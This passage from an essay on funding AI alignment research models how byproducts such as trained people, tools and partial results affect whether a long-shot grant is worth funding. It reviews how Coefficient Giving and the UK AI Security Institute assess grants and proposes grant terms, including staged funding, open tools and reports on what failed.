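A larger V doesn't make the byproducts' effect proportionally larger. If success were worth a million points, the byproducts would lower the required chance from 15 in a million to 10 in a million, which is still a reduction of about a third because B is a third of A. Byproducts therefore lower the required chance a lot only when they are worth nearly as much as the alternative.

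### Which factor matters most

Halving any one of the four multiplied factors cuts the 6 points to 3 and lowers B from 5 to 2. The factors differ in how much they could improve. The table shows what happens when one share or chance rises to its maximum of 1 and everything else stays the same.

| Factor | Value in the example | B if it were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share caused by the program | 0.5 | 11 |
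| Share that would not have come anyway | 0.3 | 19 |
| Chance of arriving in time | 0.4 | 14 |

The program with a 0.2% chance of success needs a B of just over 13 to justify the grant. Full credit for causing the byproducts would not raise B enough, and better timing would do so only if the chance of arriving in time were about 94%. But it would be enough if about 70% of the program's contribution, instead of 30%, would not have come anyway. A funder should examine this factor first, and the easiest way to raise it is to choose work that nobody else is likely to pay for. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a reason of this kind for a $7.5 million grant to an outside fund, which is to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading AI companies.

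Gross value is the most uncertain factor. If the true value is 10 instead of the estimated 100, B is slightly negative, and if it is 1,000, B is 59. A funder can seldom narrow that range much before the work begins, so it makes sense to calculate B with a low, a middle and a high figure. If only the high figure justifies the grant, the funder is betting on a rare, very valuable byproduct and should say so.

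Harm is the only factor that can reverse the decision to fund the grant with a 2% chance of success. If the expected harm were above about 11 points instead of 1, that grant would not be worth funding either, even though it had seemed worth funding without counting byproducts.

### Four errors to look for in a proposal

A common mistake is to count byproducts only for the ambitious option. Suppose the alternative is a project to improve the monitoring of AI agents, and the funder valued it at 15 by counting only the better monitoring. At a 1.2% chance of success, the ambitious program's total of 16.9 is higher. But if the monitoring project would also leave software and trained people worth 5 points, its total is 20 and the decision reverses. A proposal with this mistake typically has a page on the ambitious program's likely byproducts and describes the alternatives only by their deliverables.

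Applicants also count one benefit twice. They may list the researchers they will train, the papers those researchers will write and the software described in the papers, each at full value. A reviewer can check for this by crossing out one item and seeing whether the others lose most of their value. If they do, the items are one benefit under several names. This mistake can decide a grant. With a 0.7% chance of success, the program in the example is worth 12 points and falls short, but counting its 5 points of byproducts again under "benefits to the field" brings it to 17.

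Many applicants say that their mathematics will be "of broad interest" but don't name anyone outside alignment who would use it. The funder can ask them to name one such person and the problem that person would use the result to solve. MIRI could have named the game theorists who had been stuck on the grain-of-truth problem since 1993. A program whose applicants can't name anyone may still produce valuable byproducts, since nobody in 1951 could have named the users of soliton theory. But the funder should then credit the program only with the byproducts that an ordinary grant in the same field would leave, and the alternative use of the money usually gets the same credit.

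Raising B whenever p falls is the hardest mistake to see in a single document. Suppose an applicant begins with a 2% chance of success and one sentence about byproducts. A reviewer argues the chance down to 0.2%, and the next draft has three pages about byproducts. Comparing the drafts reveals the mistake, and a funder can prevent it by having someone write down B before anyone discusses p. B may change for a good reason, such as a new user. A lower p can even raise B if p fell because somebody is close to proving the goal impossible, since that proof would be useful. More often, B and p should fall together, because a team whose method is further from working has fewer partial results to share.

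### What funders say they count

Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", written for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is the best-known case for philanthropy that usually fails. He was open to grants with more than a 90% chance of failure, because a few enormous successes could make up for many failures. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The risky grant accomplishes nothing the other 90% of the time, so B is zero and his argument depends entirely on pV.

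Karnofsky's historical examples are also successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill. He raises survivorship bias in a footnote and replies that these donors would probably have been on short lists of the most prominent philanthropists in their fields before they made the gifts. That limits how many donors he could have picked from, but each may have backed many projects, so the base rate of success is still unknown.

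Coefficient Giving's current policy, *Hits-Based Giving*, comes a little closer to counting byproducts. Staff look for projects that would do a lot of good even if they only partly succeeded, and that would not do too much damage if they went badly. Partial success seems to mean progress towards the grant's own goal. For example, the foundation has funded work on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and might be used against malaria. This work has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. Coefficient Giving lists it among the bets that have not succeeded so far, and accepts such results as part of aiming high. Someone making the byproduct argument would count the scientific progress as a benefit.

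The policy also requires every grant to clear a minimum expected return, which would serve as A in the calculation. Grantmakers already forecast the odds of success and track how their forecasts turn out. They could do the same for byproducts, for example by estimating the probability that two outside groups will be using a tool within three years. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and tracking these forecasts would show whether that is true of byproducts.

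The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew over 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 funded. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether others can act on the results, and the team's ability to deliver. None concerns what a project would leave behind if it missed its goal. The closest is the fourth, which requires applicants to explain how they will share their findings or put them into practice.

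Some of the fund's rules discourage byproducts. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), grants do not cover equipment mainly for use after the project ends, or training, though they can pay doctoral students and postdocs for work on the project. These limits are sensible for projects that typically last two years at most, but trained people and lasting tools are the byproducts that have spread most easily from earlier alignment programs.

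A smaller AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, does apply one of the tests in the formula. UK AISI asked applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This test covers the whole project, but a funder could also apply it to each byproduct.

Neither Coefficient Giving nor AISI explicitly counts byproducts in its principles or criteria, which is consistent, because both base their case on the chance of reaching the goal. Coefficient Giving comes closest to paying for a byproduct in its 2025 call for technical safety research. The call mentions a small neural network that researchers had taken apart to see how it worked, and that others then used to test their own interpretability methods. The foundation wanted more networks like it and offered to pay for them directly, which didn't require funding a complete-solution program.

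### Grant terms that make results easier to reuse

A funder who counts byproducts can raise their value through the terms of the grant. Each of the following terms has a drawback, and Karnofsky would be wary of all of them because he preferred to back strong leaders with few or no conditions.

**Publication.** The agreement can require the team to publish its results, including at least one paper in the vocabulary of a field that might use them. AISI decides on publication limits case by case. Its grant recipients own their intellectual property but give the fund a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. This could keep a result usable after a company closes or loses interest. Writing for outsiders can take months, and a company that publishes gives up some of what it could have sold. Cycorp, for example, might have had fewer paying customers if all of Cyc had been free. Some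 results may be too dangerous to publish, so the agreement should name the person who decides whether to publish them.

With **staged funding**, the funder pays for the first part of the work and releases the rest only if the program passes a test that both sides agreed on in advance. The test needs a deadline, a required result and a judge. For a program to reverse-engineer neural networks, the test might require the team, within 18 months, to predict a model's answers to 100 unfamiliar questions better than a simple probe can. Someone outside the team would choose the questions.

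Staging can be worth more than the byproducts. Suppose that the program in the example has a 1% chance of success, so its expected value without byproducts is 10 points against an alternative worth 15. The funder now pays a third of the money first. Every program that would eventually succeed passes the test, and so do 30% of those that would fail. The chance of paying the remaining two-thirds is

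0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.31.

If unspent money goes to the alternative at the same rate of return, the expected cost is 5 + 10 × 0.31, or about 8 points. The grant then makes sense even without byproducts. The test saves about 7 points, which is more than the 5 points the byproducts were worth.

A bad test can undo this. If it also stops a fifth of the programs that would have succeeded, the expected value drops to 8 and the grant no longer quite breaks even. Researchers may also work toward passing the test instead of reaching the goal, and neglect the kind of side problems that produced much of fusion's best theory.

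In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving already asked some applicants for the figures needed to divide a grant this way. They had to say how much computing power it would take to learn whether a technique works at all, and how much more to learn whether it can compete with existing ones. The foundation's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Its founders include members of the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring targets and computing needs. Conditions like those control how fast an organization grows, but they don't set a point at which it should give up on an idea.

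The agreement should also protect people who stop for a good reason. If a project can't be finished, UK AISI may end the funding or ask for part of the money back unless the recipient has valid reasons. A researcher who suspects an approach has failed therefore has a motive to keep quiet. The agreement can remove that motive by stating that failing the named test is a valid reason.

**Open tools** are software and data that the team releases under a licence that lets anyone use them. OpenCyc was free for 16 years and still had few users, so the funder should also pay for clear instructions and for someone to answer questions. That might cost half an engineer's salary for a year or two. Open tools also help people whose work the funder would rather not speed up.

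**Outside reviewers from a field that might use the work** are the best available check on what share of the byproducts would not have appeared without the grant. A control engineer, for example, can judge whether a new safety certificate solves a problem that other engineers have, and whether another group is about to publish something similar. The organizers of the Alignment Project arranged their research priorities by discipline, as *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains, so they are well placed to find such reviewers. Besides fees and delay, the main drawback is that reviewers tend to favor questions their field already likes. Karnofsky warned that decisions made by compromise among many people rarely have an extraordinary upside. Outside reviewers should therefore estimate the value of the byproducts but have no veto over the program.

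The funder sets aside about 5% of the grant ($100,000 of a $2 million grant) for **a final report on what failed**, payable whatever the outcome. The report explains what the team tried, why each approach stopped working and what somebody else might still try. UK AISI requires a final report from Alignment Project recipients, but its staff use it to check whether the project delivered what it promised. AISI's *Challenge Fund* normally pays only at the end of a project, once AISI has approved a final evaluation report. That guarantees a report, but it gives the team a reason to make the project look successful and leaves a small group short of money until the end. The report on failure is best written before people start new jobs, so the funder should pay for the writing while they are still on staff.

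### When the terms are worth it

The terms also take up the funder's time. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion this year to AI safety, security and building up the field, and names staff time as the main limit on its work, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that would bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Negotiating a stopping test and finding outside reviewers would have taken longer. The foundation has also closed a call for proposals so that its staff could concentrate on starting new projects, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

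Suppose that the terms take up 5% of the researchers' time, which reduces both the chance of success and the gross value of the byproducts by 5%, but raise the chance that the byproducts arrive in time from 0.4 to 0.6. B then rises from 5 to about 7.6. Ignoring any extra use of the byproducts after a success, this gain outweighs the loss from the lower chance of success only if the original chance was below about 5%.

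A funder who expects a program to succeed should therefore mostly leave the researchers alone. A funder who backs a long shot partly for its byproducts has good reason to insist on these terms, and should worry if the applicants promise valuable byproducts but won't accept any of the terms.
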